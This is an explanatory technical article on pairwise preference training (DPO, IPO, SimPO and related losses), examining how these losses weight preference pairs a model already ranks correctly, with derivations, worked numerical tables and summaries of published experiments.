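# What pairwise preference training does to examples the model already ranks correctly

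## Preference pairs, the training losses and what "ranked correctly" means

Preference training is a late stage in training a chat model. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and has usually trained on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one labelled better (the *chosen* response) and the other worse (the *rejected* response), and adjust the model's weights to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which has many variants.

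In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that DPO mostly widened the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, with DPO on a public set of human comparisons and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss, the number that training is meant to lower, kept falling. Yet when the loss on held-out data was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had initially misranked were now in the right order.

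Models can also become less capable during preference training. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, ran DPO for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 as the judge, on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Average scores on seven tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning fell by 2.8 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 3.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.6 for OLMo-7B-SFT, while all three models improved their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality. The changes varied widely between tests. The Llama model gained 4.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, but lost 9.6 on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Im and colleagues had chosen their training settings by results on an earlier version of the chat test, so their tuning did not take the other scores into account.

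Researchers disagree about whether the first fact explains the second, partly because "already ranked correctly" has at least three meanings in this literature. Telling them apart takes a little mathematics.

### From a labelled pair to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). The label may come from a person, a language model acting as judge, or a scoring model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used a scoring model for some of the pairs in *SimPO*. They sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring. Whatever its source, the label usually doesn't record how close the decision was. Chen and colleagues point out that most public datasets use a single rater or release only the majority verdict, so a pair that split the raters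 almost evenly looks the same as a unanimous one.

The standard way to turn such verdicts into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

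Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from a language model by adding one layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it by making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which for one pair means lowering

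$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the network's score and $\phi$ stands for its weights. With the two scores level, the loss is 0.69. With the chosen response ahead by two it is 0.13, and with a lead of five it is 0.007. It never reaches zero, so a pair in the right order always keeps some pull on the weights, though the pull shrinks as the lead grows.

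In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is only the halfway point. The language model, which this literature calls the *policy* and writes as $\pi$, then generates responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises their expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

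The frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*. $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is an average over responses that the policy generates. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

### DPO and its zero start

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it up or down according to the reward:

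$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term in $Z(x)$, and that term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$ (with weights $\theta$), and on the reference model:

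$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big[\big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability that the policy gives to response $y$ after the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's. The *reward margin* $m$ is $\beta$ times the increase in the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the reference model. Each of the two differences in round brackets, multiplied by $\beta$, is the *implicit reward* of its response. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, describes $\beta$ as the strength of the tie to the reference model, so a small value leaves the policy free to deviate and over-optimize. Because the margin is a difference, it can grow even while the chosen response loses probability, an effect known as likelihood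 displacement.

Training normally starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so both differences in round brackets are zero and every pair in the dataset starts with a margin of $m=0$ and a loss of 0.69. This is true whether the reference model makes the chosen response a million times more likely than the rejected one or a million times less likely, because the formula subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. DPO therefore weights all pairs equally at the first step, and the weights differ only as the margins spread out.

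SimPO, a variant from Meng and colleagues, scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), drops the reference model, and subtracts a target margin from the score difference before applying the logistic function. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposes another variant, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which replaces the logistic function with a squared error that pulls the margin, before scaling by $\beta$, towards a fixed target. An IPO pair also starts with a margin of zero, whereas a SimPO pair's starting margin depends on the model's initial average log-probabilities.

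### Three ways for a pair to be "correct"

In the most literal sense, *policy ranking*, the model ranks a pair correctly when it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs ranked correctly in this sense. By *reward margin*, a DPO pair is correct when $m$ is above zero, and *reward accuracy* is the share of such pairs. A third sense, the *label gap*, does not depend on the trained model. It is the difference in quality between the two responses as scored by an outside judge or reward model. A pair with a wide gap is easy in the sense that few raters would dispute the label.

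An invented pair shows how the three can differ. Suppose the chosen response is a careful answer of 60 tokens, the rejected response is a careless answer of 40 tokens, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score out of 10 | 8 | 3 | right |
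| Log-probability before training | −60 | −50 | wrong |
| Log-probability after some DPO | −58 | −54 | wrong |
| Implicit reward after some DPO | +0.2 | −0.4 | right |
| Average per token before training | −1.00 | −1.25 | right |
| Average per token after some DPO | −0.97 | −1.35 | right |

This pair is easy by label gap, but the reference model ranks it badly wrong. Its log-probabilities differ by ten nats, which makes the careless answer about 22,000 times as probable as the careful one. DPO then raises the chosen response by two nats and lowers the rejected one by four. The margin goes from 0 to 0.6, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.44. The pair now counts towards reward accuracy, even though the careless answer is still about 55 times as probable as the careful one.

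Chen and colleagues showed that if the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the invented pair, that threshold is 0.31. With an initial deficit of 50 nats it would be 0.007, which ordinary training may never reach on that pair. A pair can also be ranked correctly while its margin is negative. If the reference model had put the chosen response ahead by ten nats and training had cut the lead to four, the policy would still rank the pair correctly, but the margin would be −0.6 and DPO would weight the pair as a mistake.

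Such conflicts are common in real data. Meng and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one on almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs with a positive reward margin. A model can therefore have a fairly high reward accuracy and a ranking accuracy near chance. Im and colleagues measured reward accuracies between 71% and 81% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs for their three DPO models, using a length-adjusted reward. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO, a widely used open model, ranked only 42% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by total probability and 54% by the per-token average. The datasets and models differ, so these figures are not directly comparable.

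The gap between 42% and 54% comes from length. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, and chosen responses tend to be longer, so ranking by total probability puts them at a disadvantage. It is debatable which version should be called "policy ranking". Meng and colleagues prefer the average because it approximates the quantity that guides generation. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model generates text from its actual probabilities and that nobody has a clear method for sampling from the averaged ones. They report both versions and add that ranking accuracy is useful for studying training but does not measure a model's quality. From here on, "policy ranking" means ranking by total probability unless otherwise noted.

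The label gap is more loosely related to the other two senses. When Chen and colleagues read through individual examples, the pairs that were easy for DPO to learn generally had less ambiguous labels, and the hard ones were substantially longer. A clear label therefore seems to help, but it does not determine the probabilities the model assigned before training, as the invented pair shows.

Papers on this subject do not always separate these senses of "ranked correctly". Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, define a correctly ranked pair by the policy's own log-probabilities and treat the reference model's preference as a kind of threshold that the pair must clear. They add that the sign of their score agrees with ordinary ranking accuracy for the vast majority of DPO-style methods. The two can disagree for SimPO, which AMaPO builds on. For example, the invented pair is ranked correctly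 by average log-probability per token but not by total log-probability.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines correctness by the implicit reward. It cites as motivation the finding by Chen and colleagues that DPO rarely repairs misranked pairs, and it describes those pairs as errors of the implicit reward model before training. But before training, both responses in every pair have the same implicit reward, and Chen and colleagues measured the policy ranking. A method that gives more weight to the pairs *FocalPO* counts as correct may therefore act on a quite different set of pairs from those Chen and colleagues tracked.

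### The competing explanations

Deng and colleagues argue that existing losses put large gradients on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, which over-optimizes those pairs (they call this "overfitting") and trains the misranked ones too little. Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the correctly ranked pairs are the useful ones and that training improves when pairs with badly wrong reward estimates get less weight. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to labels that are certain or nearly so, because DPO can then keep widening the margin until the regularization toward the reference model has no effect, whatever the value of $\beta$. Im and colleagues attribute it to likelihood displacement, which they say happens because nothing in the loss holds the total probability of the two responses steady. Chen and colleagues speculate that once a model has moved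 far from its reference, widening the margin further harms the text-generation ability it acquired in pretraining.

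## How much gradient a separated pair still receives

Several of these explanations depend on how hard a loss keeps pushing a pair that is already in the right order. For DPO, calculus settles this. The loss on one pair depends on the model only through the reward margin $m$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities drop out of the gradient:

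$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the direction in weight space that most quickly widens the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's *gradient weight*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability, given the two implicit rewards, that the label is reversed.

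| Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Widening of the gap since the reference model, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | −20 nats |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 nats |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 10 nats |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 20 nats |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 30 nats |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 nats |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 100 nats |

Beyond a margin of 2, each further unit divides the weight by roughly 2.5 to 2.7. A pair with a margin of 5 gets about 1% of the weight it started with. DPO therefore reduces the weight of pairs fairly quickly once they are separated by reward margin. But the formula has no term for the policy's own ranking, so it doesn't distinguish pairs the policy ranks correctly from pairs it misranks.

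### One pair right, one pair wrong

Two pairs trained with $\beta = 0.1$ both start with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 20 nats higher than for the rejected one in the first pair and 20 nats lower in the second.

| Reward margin | Gradient weight | Policy's gap if the reference was right | Policy's gap if the reference was wrong |
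|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +20 nats | −20 nats |
| 1 | 0.27 | +30 nats | −10 nats |
| 2 | 0.12 | +40 nats | 0 nats |
| 3 | 0.047 | +50 nats | +10 nats |

The policy ranks the misranked pair correctly only once that pair's margin reaches 2. By then its loss has fallen to 0.127 and its weight to 0.12, about a quarter of the starting weight. At any given margin, DPO gives the same weight to the pair that was already ranked correctly, and that pair's lead may have doubled in the meantime.

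The loss threshold of Chen and colleagues (their Theorem 4.1) can be restated as a threshold on the gradient weight, because a pair with loss $L$ has weight $1-e^{-L}$. A pair that the reference model misranks by $c$ nats becomes correctly ranked when its weight has dropped to $\sigma(-\beta c)$. This weight is smaller for larger initial errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.27 for a deficit of 10 nats, 0.12 for 20 nats and 0.007 for 50 nats.

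The same formula helps keep pairs in the right order if they start that way. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the pair's loss is at most 0.6, the policy also ranks it correctly. This follows because a loss below 0.69 means a positive margin, which means the gap has grown. To lose a 20-nat lead, a pair would have to fall to a margin of −2, where its weight is 0.88 and DPO strongly pushes the margin back up. The weight therefore tends to preserve whatever ranking the reference model had.

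Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the early fading on misranked pairs "premature satisfaction". A better reference model does not remove the problem. When they compared total log-probabilities on the UltraFeedback training pairs under three versions of Llama-3-8B, even the version already trained with SimPO misranked about 45% of the pairs. Their remedy, HyPO, changes one term of the DPO loss so that the reference model is treated as neutral on any pair it misranks. In the example above, the misranked pair would then start with a weight of 0.88 and still have a weight of 0.5 when the model begins to rank it correctly. The other pair's weights would be the same as under DPO.

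### What happened in training

Chen and colleagues tracked four groups of training pairs in their DPO experiment: those ranked correctly both before and after training, those ranked wrongly both times, and those that changed in either direction. In every group except the pairs that went from right to wrong, the loss fell and the reward margin rose steadily. Most of the improvement in the loss therefore came from wider margins on pairs that were already correct, or smaller deficits on pairs that stayed wrong. When the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected under 10% of the misranked pairs, and ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that loss had begun to rise.

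The under-10% figure comes from one run of Pythia 2.8B over five passes through the data. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds per model, and report the same main result for all three models: at the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, most of the pairs a model ranked correctly were ones its reference model had also ranked correctly. All of these runs used only one dataset of human comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

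DPO gives two pairs with the same reward margin the same weight, whether or not the policy ranks them correctly, so the result doesn't come from a bias in the weight towards pairs the policy already gets right. Misranked pairs made progress too, but a pair with a deficit of 30 nats that gains 15 is still misranked, so a count of flipped pairs leaves out that progress.

Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy a model would have if it solved the DPO problem perfectly, using the true share of raters behind each label. This ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by $\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen one. For Zephyr-7B-DPO on AlpacaFarm, the ideal accuracy was between 90% and 100%, depending on $\beta$, while the actual accuracy was 42%. The optimum therefore doesn't explain the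 low accuracy. Real training ends far short of it, and the shrinking weight is one reason training closes the remaining distance slowly.

Comparing HyPO with DPO partly tests how much the weight matters. Yuan and colleagues trained the same supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method, under identical settings. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs ended at 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO, and a judge preferred HyPO's answers in 55.9% of direct comparisons (the repeated figure is a coincidence). Maintaining the gradient on misranked pairs clearly helped, but about 40% of the held-out pairs were still misranked, so a fading weight can't be the whole explanation. Some of those pairs may be mislabeled. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO amplifies the error when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

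### Margins without a ceiling

The DPO weight never reaches zero, so nothing in the loss tells a separated pair to stop. How far its margin goes depends on how long training lasts. Suppose that one pair trains alone and that the gradients of its two log-probabilities stay fixed. Its margin then grows at a rate proportional to its weight:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,\sigma(-m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m + e^{m} - 1 = kt$$

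Here $t$ is training time and $k$ combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the size of the gradients. For large $m$ the exponential dominates, so the margin grows like $\log t$. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a training time of $2.7/k$, a margin of 2 takes $8.4/k$, a margin of 5 takes $152/k$ and a margin of 10 takes about $22{,}000/k$. With $\beta=0.1$, these are also the times needed to flip pairs with deficits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 nats. Flipping a pair with a 50-nat deficit therefore takes 56 times as long as flipping one with a 10-nat deficit.

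Real pairs share one set of weights, and there the classical result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the same logistic loss, on data that some setting of the weights classifies perfectly. On such data the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Gradient descent with a small fixed step makes the weight vector grow without limit:

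$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples (the "maximum margin" solution), and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. Every example's margin goes to infinity. The training loss falls quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, but the difference between the directions of $w$ and $\hat{w}$ shrinks only in proportion to about $1/\log t$.

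A linearized version of DPO has this form. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) approximates a language model near the start of DPO by a linear model whose features are the gradients of the language model's log-probabilities. A pair's margin is then $\beta v^\top\delta$, where $v$ is the vector of trained coefficients and $\delta$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Each gradient descent step adds to $v$ a multiple of the average of $\sigma(-\beta v^\top\delta)\,\delta$ over the pairs, so training is logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs. The theorem applies to the linear model if some $v$ gives every pair a positive margin, which is plausible when the model has far more weights than there are pairs.

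The theorem implies that late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest reward margins. In the long run a pair's margin grows like $s\log t$, where $s$ is at least 1 and equals 1 for the pairs closest to the boundary, so the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks like $t^{-s}$. A pair with $s=2$ soon has a negligible share of the gradient. The easy pairs' margins keep growing anyway, because the updates made for harder pairs change parameters that all the pairs share.

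How far this result carries over to actual preference training is uncertain. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth and shows that it fails for losses whose tails shrink too slowly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge* (2023) derives the same limiting direction for large constant step sizes. But Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, the type of optimizer used in most language-model training, converged to a different direction in a small example. DPO runs are also short, often a single pass over the data, and the linear approximation gets worse as the model moves away from its starting point. The qualitative finding, that margins keep growing more and more slowly for as long as training continues, is the most likely to carry over.

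The margin can grow without limit only if the rejected response's log-probability keeps falling, because the chosen response's log-probability cannot rise above zero. In the invented pair of 60 and 40 tokens, the chosen response started at −60 nats, which caps its implicit reward at 6 when $\beta=0.1$. Any margin beyond that has to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, for a single pair, DPO has no finite optimum and the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

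Validation loss can rise without the classifier getting worse. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 4,000 passes. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. As the weights grow, the model becomes more confident about everything, including the images it gets wrong, and the logistic loss is large for confident mistakes. Chen and colleagues call the part of their run after the lowest validation loss overfitting, which is correct when measured by the loss. But held-out preference pairs include many that a DPO model misorders, so growing margins alone could raise the loss without changing the order of any pair.

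### Losses that stop, and one that pulls back

DPO keeps pushing on pairs it has already separated because the gradient of its logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Other losses behave differently at large margins. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write a family of methods as $f(m)$, where $f$ is a convex function that varies by method and $m$ is DPO's reward margin. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the general gradient, in which $-f'(m)$ replaces DPO's $\sigma(-m)$.

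SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-m)$, whose weight is constant up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond. IPO uses a squared error. In its original form, which *Cal-DPO* (2024) also gives, the target is for the log-probability gap to widen by exactly $1/(2\beta)$ nats, which is a reward margin of 0.5. Tang and colleagues scale the loss differently and put the target at 1. In both versions, the weight falls linearly as the margin grows, reaching zero at the target and turning negative beyond it. If a pair overshoots the target, perhaps because of updates for other pairs, IPO narrows its gap.

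Label-smoothed DPO keeps the logistic loss but treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The weight becomes $(1-\varepsilon)-\sigma(m)$, which is zero at $m=\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a margin of 2.2, or 22 nats at $\beta=0.1$. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, derive the general version, in which each pair has its own target probability and the gradient vanishes once the model's implied preference matches it. If nine raters in ten prefer the chosen response, 2.2 is also the margin at the ideal optimum of Chen and colleagues. Ordinary DPO instead treats a single label as if every rater would agree with it.

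The next table shows each weight divided by its value at a margin of zero, so every method starts at 1. SimPO has no reference model, so its margin here is $\beta d$, where $d$ is the gap in average log-probability per token. Its weight is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, with the target margin $\gamma$ set to 1.

| Loss | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
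| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1.30 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| SLiC (hinge part) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Label-smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.95 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 | −0.23 |

When the margin is relative to a reference model, a loss that stops early to avoid wasted effort on separated pairs also stops early on misranked ones. With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target is a widening of 5 nats. The pair that the reference model misranked by 20 nats would therefore end with a deficit of 15, and IPO penalizes the further widening needed to correct the ranking. The hinge loss in the table stops at a widening of 10 nats and also leaves the pair misranked. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ stops just after the pair becomes correctly ranked. Chen and colleagues prove a counterpart of their theorem for IPO. A smaller $\beta$ moves all of these stopping points outward, but it does so for correctly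 ranked pairs too.

SimPO avoids this conflict because its weight depends on the policy's own probabilities. With $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1$, a pair whose chosen response is ahead by one nat per token starts with a weight of 0.18, and a pair whose chosen response is behind by one nat per token starts with 0.97. DPO would start both at 0.5. SLiC can behave similarly to SimPO. In the version that *3D-Properties* (2024) analyses, the hinge acts on the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model. Once a pair passes its target, the hinge goes flat and no longer pushes the rejected response down, but a supervised term keeps raising the chosen one.

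AMaPO and FocalPO reshape these curves in nearly opposite directions, but it is less clear how much the shape matters in practice. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with logistic, hinge, squared and three other losses over a range of $\beta$, and compared checkpoints using an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks had similar heights and came at similar distances, but the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. Evidently, a loss with a finite target can also over-optimize, and a logistic loss with a suitable $\beta$ and stopping time can do about as well as one with a built-in stop.

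Zhai and colleagues report a larger advantage on small TinyLlama models. On their summarization test, IPO scored 2.44, DPO scored 2.24, and their own soft-label method scored 2.97. That method also samples fresh responses during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the soft labels. They tested only one model family and scored summaries with a different reward model, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

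### Demand: where the push nearly ends

The gradient of a logistic loss never reaches exactly zero, but it becomes negligible once the margin is large enough. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that collapse into repeating a single token, sets the practical stopping point at a scaled margin of 5, where the weight has fallen to about 1% of its value at zero margin. Dividing by length gives what the paper calls the loss's *demand*, the gap per token, in nats, beyond which the loss does little to widen it.

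DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response. A scaled margin of 5 at $\beta=0.1$ is therefore a total of 50 nats, for responses that average 182 tokens in the UltraFeedback pairs Li and colleagues used. SimPO averages over tokens, and its target $\gamma$ adds $\gamma/\beta$ to the required gap. Li and colleagues' main loss also averages over tokens, but it has no target and uses a small $\beta$.

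| Loss | Calculation | Demand per token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5 / (0.1 × 182) | about 0.3 nat |
| SimPO, β = 2.5, γ = 1 | (5 + 1) / 2.5 | 2.4 nats |
| Per-token ranking loss, β = 0.12 | 5 / 0.12 | about 42 nats |

DPO and the per-token loss use nearly equal values of $\beta$, but the average per-token margins at which their gradients fade differ by a factor of about 150. This is because summing over 182 tokens has roughly the same effect as averaging and multiplying $\beta$ by 182, so DPO's $\beta=0.1$ acts like a $\beta$ of about 18 applied to averages. DPO's gradient fades once the probability of the average token in the chosen response has gained a factor of 1.3 over that of the average token in the rejected one. The factor is 11 for SimPO and about $10^{18}$ for the per-token loss, which is more separation than any ordinary text requires.

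Demand is not a prediction that a run will get that far, and the cut-off of 5 is a convention. Demand also falls as responses get longer when the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. DPO's demand is 1.25 nats per token for 40-token responses and 0.05 for 1,000-token responses.

The starting point of the requirement also matters for separated pairs. DPO requires a gain of 50 nats over the reference model's gap before a pair's weight falls to 0.007. The pair that started 20 nats ahead would then have a lead of 70 nats, and the pair that started 20 nats behind would have a lead of 30. SimPO requires an absolute gap, so a pair that begins halfway there has only half as far to go. Adding a reference model does not lower the requirement, though. When Li and colleagues added one to their per-token loss, the requirement stayed at 42 nats.

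### Why the weight is not the size of the update

The size of a pair's update depends on both the gradient weight, which is a single number, and the square bracket in the DPO gradient, which is a vector. This vector is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and its length can vary a great deal between pairs with the same weight.

When two responses are similar, the difference between their gradients is small. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task whose correct answer returns the largest element of a list. A rejected answer that returns the smallest element differs from the correct one on the feature that matters. A rejected answer that returns the larger of zero and the largest element shares most of its features with the correct one, so much of the two gradients cancels. Both pairs have the same weight, 0.5, at the start of DPO.

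*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that, apart from the effect of the margin, DPO makes strong updates when both responses are improbable. The reason appears in the gradients that *3D-Properties* writes out for IPO and SLiC, which contain a factor of one over the response's probability. This factor grows without limit as a rejected response becomes less probable, but it is the derivative with respect to the probability itself, which training does not adjust directly. The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. That derivative is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, so the improbable token gets about a hundred times the gradient, but the derivative can't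 exceed 1. At the level of these scores, the exponential decline of the weight therefore eventually outweighs the effect of low probability, and a very well separated pair gets a tiny update.

Between those extremes, a separated pair can still contribute a fair amount of gradient, and a batch may contain many such pairs. Suppose 90 pairs in a batch of 100 have a margin of 3 and the other ten have a margin of zero. The 90 separated pairs have a combined weight of 4.3, and the other ten have 5.0. The separated pairs could easily dominate the update if their gradients point in similar directions. If their gradients vary more in direction than those of the other ten, much of their contribution cancels.

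The gradient also depends on the factor in front of the weight, which is $\beta$ for DPO but $\beta$ divided by the response length for a loss that averages over tokens. At a margin of zero, the per-token loss with $\beta=0.12$ therefore pushes on the total log-probabilities about 150 times more weakly than DPO with $\beta=0.1$. By this measure, a loss with a higher demand pushes more weakly, but its push lasts longer.

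Adam and similar optimizers divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which removes most of any constant factor. This also offsets part of the decline when the weights of all pairs shrink together, so a late batch of well-separated pairs can move the model further than its raw gradient suggests. In the simpler case of linear classifiers with an exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues showed that taking larger steps to compensate for vanishing gradients improves the margin's convergence rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$.

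Cai and colleagues also have evidence that the vector affects results. They used DPO to train a student model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on programming problems. They varied only the source of the rejected responses and kept the prompts, chosen responses, reference model and training settings fixed, so every pair began with a weight of 0.5. The trained model solved 59.7% of held-out problems when its original version had written all the rejected responses, and 63.3% when a one-billion-parameter Llama model had written them. Across student sizes, using gibberish of matching length as the rejected responses improved results little more than further training on the chosen responses alone.

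## The view that training overfits to easy pairs

DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that this can push the rejected response's probability to zero when a label looks certain. Suppose every rater prefers the first of two responses to a prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The exact solution of the RLHF objective divides that difference by $\beta$, which developers set to hold the policy near its reference model. Infinity divided by any $\beta$ is still infinity, so the second response ends up with a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is.

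Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the chosen response. The best reward margin is then $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. If the dataset records a single rating, though, the observed share is 100% and the best margin for the recorded data is infinite. New ratings of the same pair reveal the cost:

| Reward margin | Loss on the recorded label | Average loss on new ratings |
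|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.01 |

At a margin of 5, the model predicts new ratings worse than it did before training. This is overfitting in the statistical sense, meaning that a closer fit to the training data worsens results on held-out data of the same kind.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO and RLHF reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both methods maximize the average log-odds that a response beats an alternative, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In log-odds, raising the probability of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO rewards the probability itself, so the first improvement counts for 0.9 percentage points and the second for 41. In the two-response example, if the reference model gives each response 50%, IPO's best policy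 gives the preferred response 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$. DPO's best policy gives it 100% at any $\beta$.

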